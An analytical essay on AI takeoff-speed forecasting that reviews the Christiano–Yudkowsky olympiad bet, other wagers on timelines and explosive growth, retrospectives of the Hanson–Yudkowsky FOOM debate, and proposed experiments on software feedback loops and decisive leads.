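The bet came out of conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano in November 2021, when they could not find a sharper disagreement. Yudkowsky had already named other events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years. Christiano, who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2008, at first thought an AI was well over five years away from winning a gold medal there. He raised his estimate of the probability that same week, after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals.

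Christiano and Yudkowsky bet their credibility as forecasters, not money, and Christiano posted the final numbers in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that, for at least one International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

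Christiano wrote that if he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. A gold medal would suggest to him that progress depended more on engineering effort than on gradually scaling up models. A silver or bronze medal would not change his views. He also thought he would learn little from the bet about whether progress is continuous in crowded and valuable fields, because few people worked on theorem proving and it had little economic importance.

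Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the result. The AI had to solve enough problems for gold without partial credit, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI could write many proofs and choose which to submit, but its developers could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. At one point before the result, traders put the chance of a gold medal at 45 per cent.

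In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model had the same time as the students and no tools or internet access. Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up.

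The Manifold market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

Yudkowsky might have lost under slightly different rules. The IMO Grand Challenge, the source of many of the bet's terms, required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had called this requirement a foolish obstacle and forecast only that the technology would exist. The models that won gold were not public, and Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no. Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would resolve to yes only if the Grand Challenge or a similar prize recognised a winner. Traders there eventually gave that a 0.1% chance.

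### What the win was worth

A forecaster earns credit according to how much more likely he thought the outcome was than his opponent did. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. His gain would have been smaller because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so the lack of one would have been only weak evidence for either side.

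Yudkowsky could have earned more by giving a higher probability, as Christiano invited him to do, but he would also have risked losing more.

| Chance of gold given by Yudkowsky | His gain if an AI wins gold | Christiano's gain if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 16 per cent (actual) | 1.0 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 30 per cent | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

One bit is a factor of two. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's judgement twice the weight of Christiano's, and it would take more than four such wins in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even a factor of two is probably too much. Christiano originally suggested it, but after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano agreed that a much smaller change would be reasonable.

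### Faster progress or a sudden leap

The gold medals are good evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected. He wrote before the contest that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The 2025 Olympiad results are weaker evidence of a sudden leap. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, though it took longer than the contest allows and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for it. The 2025 models made an advance by working in ordinary language and within the time limit, but they solved only one more problem. Several developers also reached this level at about the same time, including OpenAI, Google and Harmonic, which solved the same five problems with formal proofs. In the takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008,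 by contrast, one project finds something that the others lack.

Some of the details fit his view better. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's result came from an idea few people had believed in and surprised many of its researchers. But Google got the same score in the same contest with a somewhat different approach, so the idea cannot have been essential.

Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in an easy year. Instead, the winners were language models from a line of reasoning models that had been improving quickly since the autumn of 2024. The increase he had planned in his probability of a hard takeoff, from 30 to 50 per cent, therefore looks too large, because he had linked it to progress that did not come from scaling up machine learning.

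The set of problems also helped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single hard problem, and just one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. AI had already solved harder problems than those five, including one rated 30 that a Google model solved in May 2025 and one rated 40 that AlphaProof solved the year before. The contest therefore lacked the most informative kind of problem, one slightly beyond what AI could already do.

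Epoch AI thinks the models mainly showed greater reliability. The models had one submission for each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that a computer can't automatically check. With a second hard problem, the same models might have solved only four and missed gold, though the score needed for gold also tends to be lower in harder years. Christiano had allowed for an unusually easy contest in his 8 per cent forecast, so luck with the problems doesn't undo Yudkowsky's win, but it is a reason not to treat the win as evidence of a new ability that appeared in July 2025.

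### Bets that test only timelines

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged a claim from April 2022 that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

- AI scores above 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.
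- AI scores above 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80 per cent of a set of competition-level programming problems.
- AI wins gold at the IMO, by Christiano's criteria.
- A company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
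- Tesla's self-driving cars make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version that ran until 2030, in which the other side would risk $3,000 to win $1,000. Two people accepted bets. Within months, after a breakthrough on the MATH benchmark, Barnett put his chance of winning by 2026 at only about half. He conceded in March 2023, before he had technically lost, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the first deadline. Barnett wrote afterwards that they had made quite poor predictions and he was surprised more people had not taken the bet. On MMLU, for example, where random guessing scores 25 per cent, the trend already pointed to more than 90 per cent within a few years.

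The concessions show that AI passed tests sooner than two careful sceptics expected, but not what happens after AI reaches human level. Barnett did not believe in a fast takeoff and saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so he could lose this bet without giving up that view. Some people with short timelines would also have had good reason to refuse the bet because, as one reader pointed out, an AI might take over every country while still being unable to wash dishes.

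The same is true of the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which the writer made with Michael Vassar at even odds in early 2023 and won. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 2.6 bits against Christiano's 8 per cent, much more than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent did, but the writer had a year more of AI progress to go on than Christiano and Yudkowsky had.

Yudkowsky also has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about the end of the world. A reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer explained that Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay him back with winnings if the world survives until 1 January 2030. Paying first avoids the problem that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. But the bet tests only whether disaster comes before 2030, because a disaster in 2029 would count the same whether the takeoff before it had lasted a day or three years.

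### Bets on explosive growth

A bet tests takeoff speed only if it depends on how abruptly something changes or what happens first. Christiano offered Yudkowsky one in the comments on his 2022 post. He gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of world growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early if, for example, output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before, because there would probably be no time left for four years of fast growth. Christiano found the bet somewhat unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

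A much larger bet from August 2026 comes closer to testing takeoff than the olympiad bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks its chance of winning is above 20 per cent.

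Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person falls from 100 to 90 and then rises to 105 the next year, it has grown by nearly 17 per cent but is only 5 per cent above its peak, so Moll's side would not lose the bet. The terms also count only human beings as people, in case official statistics ever include AIs in the population. Nobody has put money in escrow, and the bet is still open.

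If MacAskill's side wins, Yudkowsky's forecast that growth would stay near 5 per cent until the end will look wrong. But the win would not show that takeoff was slow in Christiano's sense, because output could still double the following year without a four-year doubling first. A win for Moll's side would be harder to interpret, since the deadline makes this partly a bet on timelines. AI might have stalled, or companies might only have needed until 2036 to make full use of it.

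### How forecasters have done on pace

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that level by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

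The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that 169 people had answered in an earlier tournament, in 2022, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so experts may still have had an advantage on AI.

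People who expected very fast progress have not always underestimated it. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that leads to superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace on a corrected version. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion that Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted. These forecasts cover the period before the scenario's takeoff, so their accuracy is little evidence about the takeoff itself.

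Benchmark forecasts are also an imperfect guide to what someone thinks about powerful AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone might expect it much later simply because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil differ crucially on this point, and Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

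Todd's largest miss shows why a surprising score need not mean a sudden jump. He predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September. If the odds of solving a typical problem doubled every three months, the score would rise from 32 to 94 per cent in fifteen months at a steady rate of improvement. A forecast that was a little over a year too slow would then miss by 62 points, even if no model was far ahead of the one before it.

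## Who claims to have been right

Todd could tell how far off his FrontierMath forecast was because it had a number and a date. Most predictions in the takeoff debate had neither, so people on every side have been able to conclude that events proved them right.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that forecasts about powerful AI usually combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone who predicted that AI would help build better AI was right about the direction. That doesn't confirm foom, which was supposed to take weeks or hours, because a ten-year takeoff would also begin with AI helping to build better AI. A person can also be right about what causes AI progress but wrong about its pace, its continuity or how widely it spreads. When judging a claim to have been right, it helps to ask what the person predicted beforehand,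 whether the rival view predicted anything different, and whether the words still mean what they meant then.

### 1a3orn's review

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn searched some 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for predictions that later events had tested, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. A prediction counted for Yudkowsky if what happened would have surprised someone who believed Hanson much more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, and vice versa. This rule can settle cases in which no prediction has been strictly refuted. Cyc still has customers and might recover, but anyone who shared Hanson's hopes for it in 2008 would have been surprised by how little it mattered.

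| Yudkowsky's position | 1a3orn's verdict | Part of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Cause |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Which technology comes first |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Locality |
| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | Hanson | Locality |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson | Cause |
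| With the right design, human knowledge is unimportant | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | Cause |
| Simple designs will generalise widely | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may not have predicted it | Cause |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, on a small sample, and that other readers might reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn also preferred Hanson's method. Hanson had used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread, whereas Yudkowsky's inferences from human evolution had misled him about compute. But Hanson also used past rates of progress to estimate that human-level AI might take centuries, and that estimate has held up badly.

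In the comments, Christiano disagreed with some of the verdicts. He would have judged Yudkowsky right on the question about exchanging learned content, because companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse surprisingly little. Another reader thought 1a3orn had misunderstood the question about improvements. According to this reader, Yudkowsky meant improvements that an AI makes to its own thinking, which in a neural network would be changes to its weights. Those changes are of little use to a different network, even if two companies can adopt the same better design.

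These objections change the score considerably, even though the critics and 1a3orn largely agree about what has happened in AI. The first five verdicts, which 1a3orn considered fairly easy, favour Hanson by three to two. With Christiano's change they favour Yudkowsky by three to two, and with both changes by four to one. One reader compared such predictions to astrology, arguing that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true, it may never have been clear. That criticism is fair for the two questions about sharing, but it applies much less to Cyc and compute, where most readers agree on who was closer.

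Counting verdicts also treats mild and severe surprises alike. Hanson thought emulations were only slightly more likely than AI to come first. If he had given AI a 45 per cent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 80 per cent, Yudkowsky would gain about 0.8 bits, less than he gained from the olympiad bet. For most of the other questions, neither man gave a probability that anyone could score.

Christiano was willing to judge only a few points so far. He thought Yudkowsky had a clear advantage on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson on the importance of compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. He thought it reasonable to wait before judging most of the others, since Hanson believed powerful AI was still far away and Yudkowsky expected much to change before an intelligence explosion.

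None of the seven questions is about how fast an AI could improve itself or whether its abilities would jump when it did. 1a3orn chose only predictions that had strong evidence for or against them within about fifteen years, which ruled out the central claim. The review is therefore better evidence of whether Hanson or Yudkowsky understood the development of AI than of whether foom will happen.

A forecaster can also be right without having had good reasons for confidence. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that nobody should have been highly confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet answered many possible arguments for a slow one. When people later published such arguments, some readers became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. Garfinkel admitted that he cherry-picked his examples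 of Yudkowsky's mistakes. A critic replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that many other researchers look better only because they never made a big claim. This reply is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but not to adopt his probabilities.

### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

Yudkowsky claimed vindication in October 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. The program surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself, using four of Google's specialised chips. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two.

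In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero contradicted two of Hanson's expectations. Hanson expected accumulated knowledge to keep AI from improving too quickly, but according to Yudkowsky the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead, although Hanson expected companies to depend on components from many others. Yudkowsky added that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, and wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

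But he had not predicted any of this. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". The result was evidence that AI could improve faster than either man had expected, at least at one game.

Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but most software still solved problems by combining such tools in complicated ways. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, and thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow.

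Hanson was right that a board game could not settle the question. But his reply also let him treat any single program as one more tool, so it was hard for one program to be evidence against his view. A reader who leaned towards that view proposed a better test, which was whether AI systems would keep becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

Language models have come close to passing that test. Networks of broadly the same design now write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and developers do not have to build a separate module for each skill. Many refinements have made training more complicated, but the models are much more general than Hanson expected, so Yudkowsky was closer on this point.

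Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter, but the need for it has not slowed AI down as much as he expected. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view now required assuming that AIs could not quickly absorb what humans had learned over centuries, and he asked people to write that assumption down. In a training run of a few months, a language model now absorbs a large share of what people have written.

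### Yudkowsky's later concessions

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had advanced much earlier and faster than in the picture he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. In another conversation, which 1a3orn quotes, he said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler design and could do a wider range of things than he had argued for. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the published debate for this argument and could not find it. Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI able to replace a human biologist could also learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the range of things an AI can do rather than the simplicity of its design.

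An outcome more extreme than Yudkowsky expected favours him over Hanson on whether AI would be general and fast or narrow and slow. But they also disagreed about the cause, and the evidence on that counts against Yudkowsky. Much of deep learning's progress came from very large amounts of compute and human writing, which he had thought largely unnecessary. He had also expected an AI to make almost no progress until it was good at improving itself, and then to take off. Instead, people made AI steadily more useful for years before it could contribute much to its own development. None of this settles how much an AI above human level could improve itself.

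Yudkowsky has since made a concession in the other direction. In an online discussion, he confirmed that he had been wrong and that AI had taken longer than he expected to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He did not withdraw his older point that a vast range of possible intelligence lies above Einstein.

Together, these two errors favour Christiano's view. If AI becomes broadly capable earlier than expected and then takes longer to pass through the range of human ability, people have more time with systems that are useful but not overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano predicted such a period, although he also expected those systems to transform the economy.

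### Claims for Christiano's view

Yudkowsky gave Christiano some credit in 2021. He said GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and that those views seemed close to Christiano's.

In early 2023 Christiano argued that AI revenue was already evidence for a slow takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. People who expected a fast takeoff thought the figure would be lower but did not say how much lower. Christiano assumed they would spread their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million to $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion would then rule out a third of the possibilities and multiply the odds of a slow takeoff over a fast one by 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached together, would multiply the original odds by three.

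Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that he had not predicted this. He thought that the systems of 2023 were not early versions of the AI that would take off, so his view of takeoff implied nothing about how much they would earn. Christiano answered that if such systems transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff, so anyone who expected a fast one had to believe that their impact would be limited.

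Christiano is right that the fast view must rule out very large revenues at some point, but he chose his opponents' probabilities for them, so the factor of three is only illustrative. Yudkowsky did make a rough prediction for the fast view in 2021, when he doubted that weak AI could change the economy much. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who thought a sudden takeoff by a small team was very unlikely, estimated that the massive investment in AI should shift the odds by about a factor of two towards a slower takeoff.

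By 2026, people were also citing the economic evidence in support of Yudkowsky. One of them argued that anyone shown the latest programming agents back in 2021 would have expected them to change the economy far more than they had, and that life might therefore seem fairly normal to most people until shortly before superintelligence. A reader replied that AI revenue was already about 0.4 per cent of American output and growing very fast. The reader doubted that revenue would reach $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, as Christiano seemed to have expected, but thought it would probably pass $1 trillion, which is closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale.

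People who say takeoff has been slow often mean only that AI has improved gradually. By Christiano's definition, neither side has been proved right yet, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, considers "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad concepts, partly because people define them in several ways.

If takeoff lasts as long as Davidson forecast in 2023, both sides could claim to have expected it. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that he expected AI to need about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander had previously called this kind of change a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that AI might take a couple of years to go from below human level to far above it.

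### The rival claims of 2026

In September 2026 Naam published a case against an intelligence explosion that included a heading about not seeing signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report undercut the heading, but a single doubling of the pace does not refute Naam's main claim that the feedback loop is too weak to cause runaway progress. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

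Patel read METR's finding very differently. In November he wrote that AI was already dramatically speeding up AI research and would lead to superintelligence by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He also cited OpenAI's figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who used AI most, use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The increase suggests that these researchers found the agents worth using, but it doesn't show how much more research they completed.

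Patel made a new prediction in 2026 rather than claiming that events had confirmed an old one. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he recalled having long argued that AI's poor ability to learn made it less productive. He changed his mind partly because of mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, so he expects AI's skill at well-defined problems to be worth even more to AI companies than to mathematicians.

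Faster research at Anthropic does not support Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's either. Christiano wrote in 2018 that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, and a company that uses AI to double its pace fits that description well. Hanson also expected better tools to help people make better tools. The finding is mainly evidence against the view that AI would contribute little to AI research.

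Some people who expect a fast takeoff say that smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against their view, because they predicted a sudden change only once AI could do AI research. This is a reasonable reading of the original argument, but Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view, and it did not do AI research either. If rapid progress before that point is evidence for a sudden takeoff, smooth progress before it should be some evidence against one.

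Claude Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty. Looking back at Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability equal to a nation state's. An ability that surprises its developers fits Yudkowsky's view that smooth graphs can hide sudden effects. But Christiano also allowed for jumps in particular skills, and the model was only about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's broad index. Anthropic also didn't keep the ability to itself for long, since by June an open Chinese model was only months behind the leaders in computer security.

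The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also become less clear. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, uses it to mean AI becoming godlike almost instantly after crossing a threshold, and doubts that this is the right thing to argue about. Patel uses it to mean automated research packing many years of progress into one, with AI matching the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. Patel could be right even if Smith's version never happens. Smith is agnostic about the explosion and, in introducing Naam's article, wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way.

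## Claims that present evidence cannot test

All the evidence so far comes from companies where people still run the research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, but it did none of that work fully autonomously. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one disagree mainly about what happens once AI also does the work that people still do.

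People may be limiting how much AI speeds up projects. If they still do a tenth of a project at their old speed, it can go at most ten times as fast, but if they do only a hundredth, it can go up to a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up a project more than automating all the earlier ones. But people may also be making AI look better than it is, because they choose which problems are worth working on and throw out bad results.

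All the existing measurements also come from years when companies kept buying more chips, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to happen on roughly the chips that a company already had.

The period before full automation still matters. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a possible large acceleration during that period, and by November METR thought one was probably under way. Full automation might also come soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a more cautious extrapolation by Chan and his co-authors, in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

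### A feedback loop with no new chips

Anthropic's faster progress fits both views of the software feedback loop. Those who think the loop can sustain itself can point out that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Sceptics can answer that compute kept growing, and that the extra labour might have achieved much less without that growth. Most central estimates of r, the returns to research, are close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the conclusion about whether the loop can sustain itself.

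The clearest test would be for a company to freeze its compute, let AI do as much of the research as possible, and time each doubling of software efficiency. If each doubling took less time than the last, the loop would be sustaining itself. But in the earlier example, noisy data could easily hide the difference between an r of 1.5 and an r of 0.75 at the second doubling, and five doublings take about two years with r at 1.5 and more than three with r at 0.75. No company is likely to stop buying chips for that long while its competitors carry on.

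Smaller experiments are more realistic, and Ho and Whitfill called for some in 2025. A company could give some of its research teams a tenth of the usual compute for six months and see how much less they achieve. The table shows the expected results for different values of σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. It assumes that the two matter equally.

| σ | Research input with a tenth of the compute | Research input with 1,000 times the labour and the usual compute |
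|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 per cent of normal | 2 times normal |
| 1 | 32 per cent of normal | 32 times normal |
| 2 | 43 per cent of normal | 266 times normal |

The experiment would have to be precise enough to distinguish 32 per cent from 43 to show whether a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input about 30-fold or more than 250-fold. People might also find ways to save compute if they had longer than six months, and σ could change when labour becomes so much more plentiful. A company could get closer to the conditions of an explosion by keeping the number of chips fixed and varying how many AI agents share them.

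Davidson proposes a test of how much past progress depended on growing compute. Suppose a company trained its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The company then trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, the gain without extra compute is only 2.5-fold.

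Davidson made up these numbers and expects the real correction to be small. But on a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is only about three-quarters of a 3.3-fold one, so the correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is enough to change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

### Weeks or years beyond expert level

AI's record in mathematics fits either a very fast or a fairly slow rise beyond expert level. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. That progress was very fast for mathematics, but it took fourteen months, and people developed several new models in that time. A fully automated AI company might do the same work in a few weeks, or it might still have to wait months for each new model to finish training.

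Even some people who forecast an intelligence explosion expect a slower one than Yudkowsky originally did. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Since GPT-3 came out in 2020, this would be about six years of progress.

The time between generations of AI is probably the best early evidence. If it stayed at several months even when AI did most of the development work, a takeoff within weeks would look unlikely. If an AI became much better at many unrelated tasks by rewriting the software around itself, without a new training run, the faster forecast would look more plausible. Neither observation would be conclusive. In the first case, a more capable AI might still find a way to shorten the cycle, and in the second, the AI might run out of improvements that need no retraining. Only the takeoff itself could settle the question,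 and if it lasted weeks, people would have little time to act on the answer.

### A lead that becomes decisive

The leading companies have stayed within months of one another, but AI progress has been slow enough to give competitors time to catch up. According to GovAI's paper, an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Someone who agrees with Hanson can reply that AI would also speed up copying.

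How quickly competitors match each advance as progress accelerates would help to distinguish Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's. Each time the pace doubles, competitors have to halve their delay to stay equally close in ability. A delay that shrank this quickly would favour Hanson's view, while a gap in ability that widened for several years would favour Yudkowsky's. The comparison would have to include unreleased models.

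A large gap in ability would still not prove that the leader could dominate everyone else. Computer security tests could give partial evidence, for example by checking whether defenders with six-month-old models can keep out attackers with the newest ones. But only an attempt to use the lead would show whether it was decisive, and others might prevent that attempt. GovAI's paper warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. If governments intervened at that point, nobody would learn what the lead could have achieved.

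### Which doubling comes first

World growth of about 3 per cent a year is compatible with both a gradual takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, and a fast takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes first. Public statistics will settle the question if output ever doubles within a year, but it may never do so.

Some evidence would arrive a few years earlier. Several years in which the world economy grew by 10 to 30 per cent a year would support Christiano's view. If AI were doing nearly all AI research while the world economy still grew by less than 5 per cent a year, a fast takeoff by his definition would become more likely, though not certain, because companies might take another decade to put the resulting AI to use.

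### Solving problems and choosing them

AI is now extremely good at mathematical problems that people have already stated precisely. Patel and Ord disagree about whether this skill carries over to choosing research directions.

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, August 2026) describes proof as the latest part of mathematics that machines have begun to take over. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers now do. Software has also largely automated rearranging and solving equations. In each case, mathematicians moved on to other work. Ord thinks that once machines take over proof, mathematicians could concentrate on asking good questions and opening new fields.

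Asking good questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. The possible one-line mathematical statements outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond and recognise a good question on sight would not have time to find the interesting ones by going through them all. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. If the theorem takes 100 bits to write down, whoever asked the question supplied 99 of them.

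New fields can be even harder to find. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but people took another two thousand years to think of them. He sees very little evidence either way about whether AI can find new fields. There are no good benchmarks for this work, so developers lack a good way to reward it in training. He allows that AI may learn to do it very soon.

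Patel replied in November that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without any ability to ask powerful questions. He also thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years without much new theory, and he expects many of the remaining improvements to come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which current AI is unusually good at.

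Patel's argument is strongest when everyone already agrees on the goal, such as a lower pretraining loss for the same compute. An AI can then work on the problem without having chosen it, just as OpenAI's agents did not have to decide that the Navier–Stokes equations were important. But finding out whether a new training method works often takes much more compute than checking a finished proof, so an AI that chooses its experiments badly cannot make up for it by running a million of them.

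The goal itself can also be wrong. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that most of the work of building general AI is finding measures that developers can improve without gaming them. Patel answered that many suitable measures exist. Besides loss on unseen text, he suggested how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and how quickly it could work out general relativity from text written before 1700. He also pointed out that researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it turned out to be useful for much else.

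OpenAI's history partly supports Wu. As Lorica points out, o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. An AI told only to reduce that loss would have had no reason to develop the reinforcement learning behind much of the gain. Patel's measure of open mathematical problems would probably have rewarded reinforcement learning, so a varied set of tests would avoid this mistake, though it might still miss an important ability that nobody had thought to measure.

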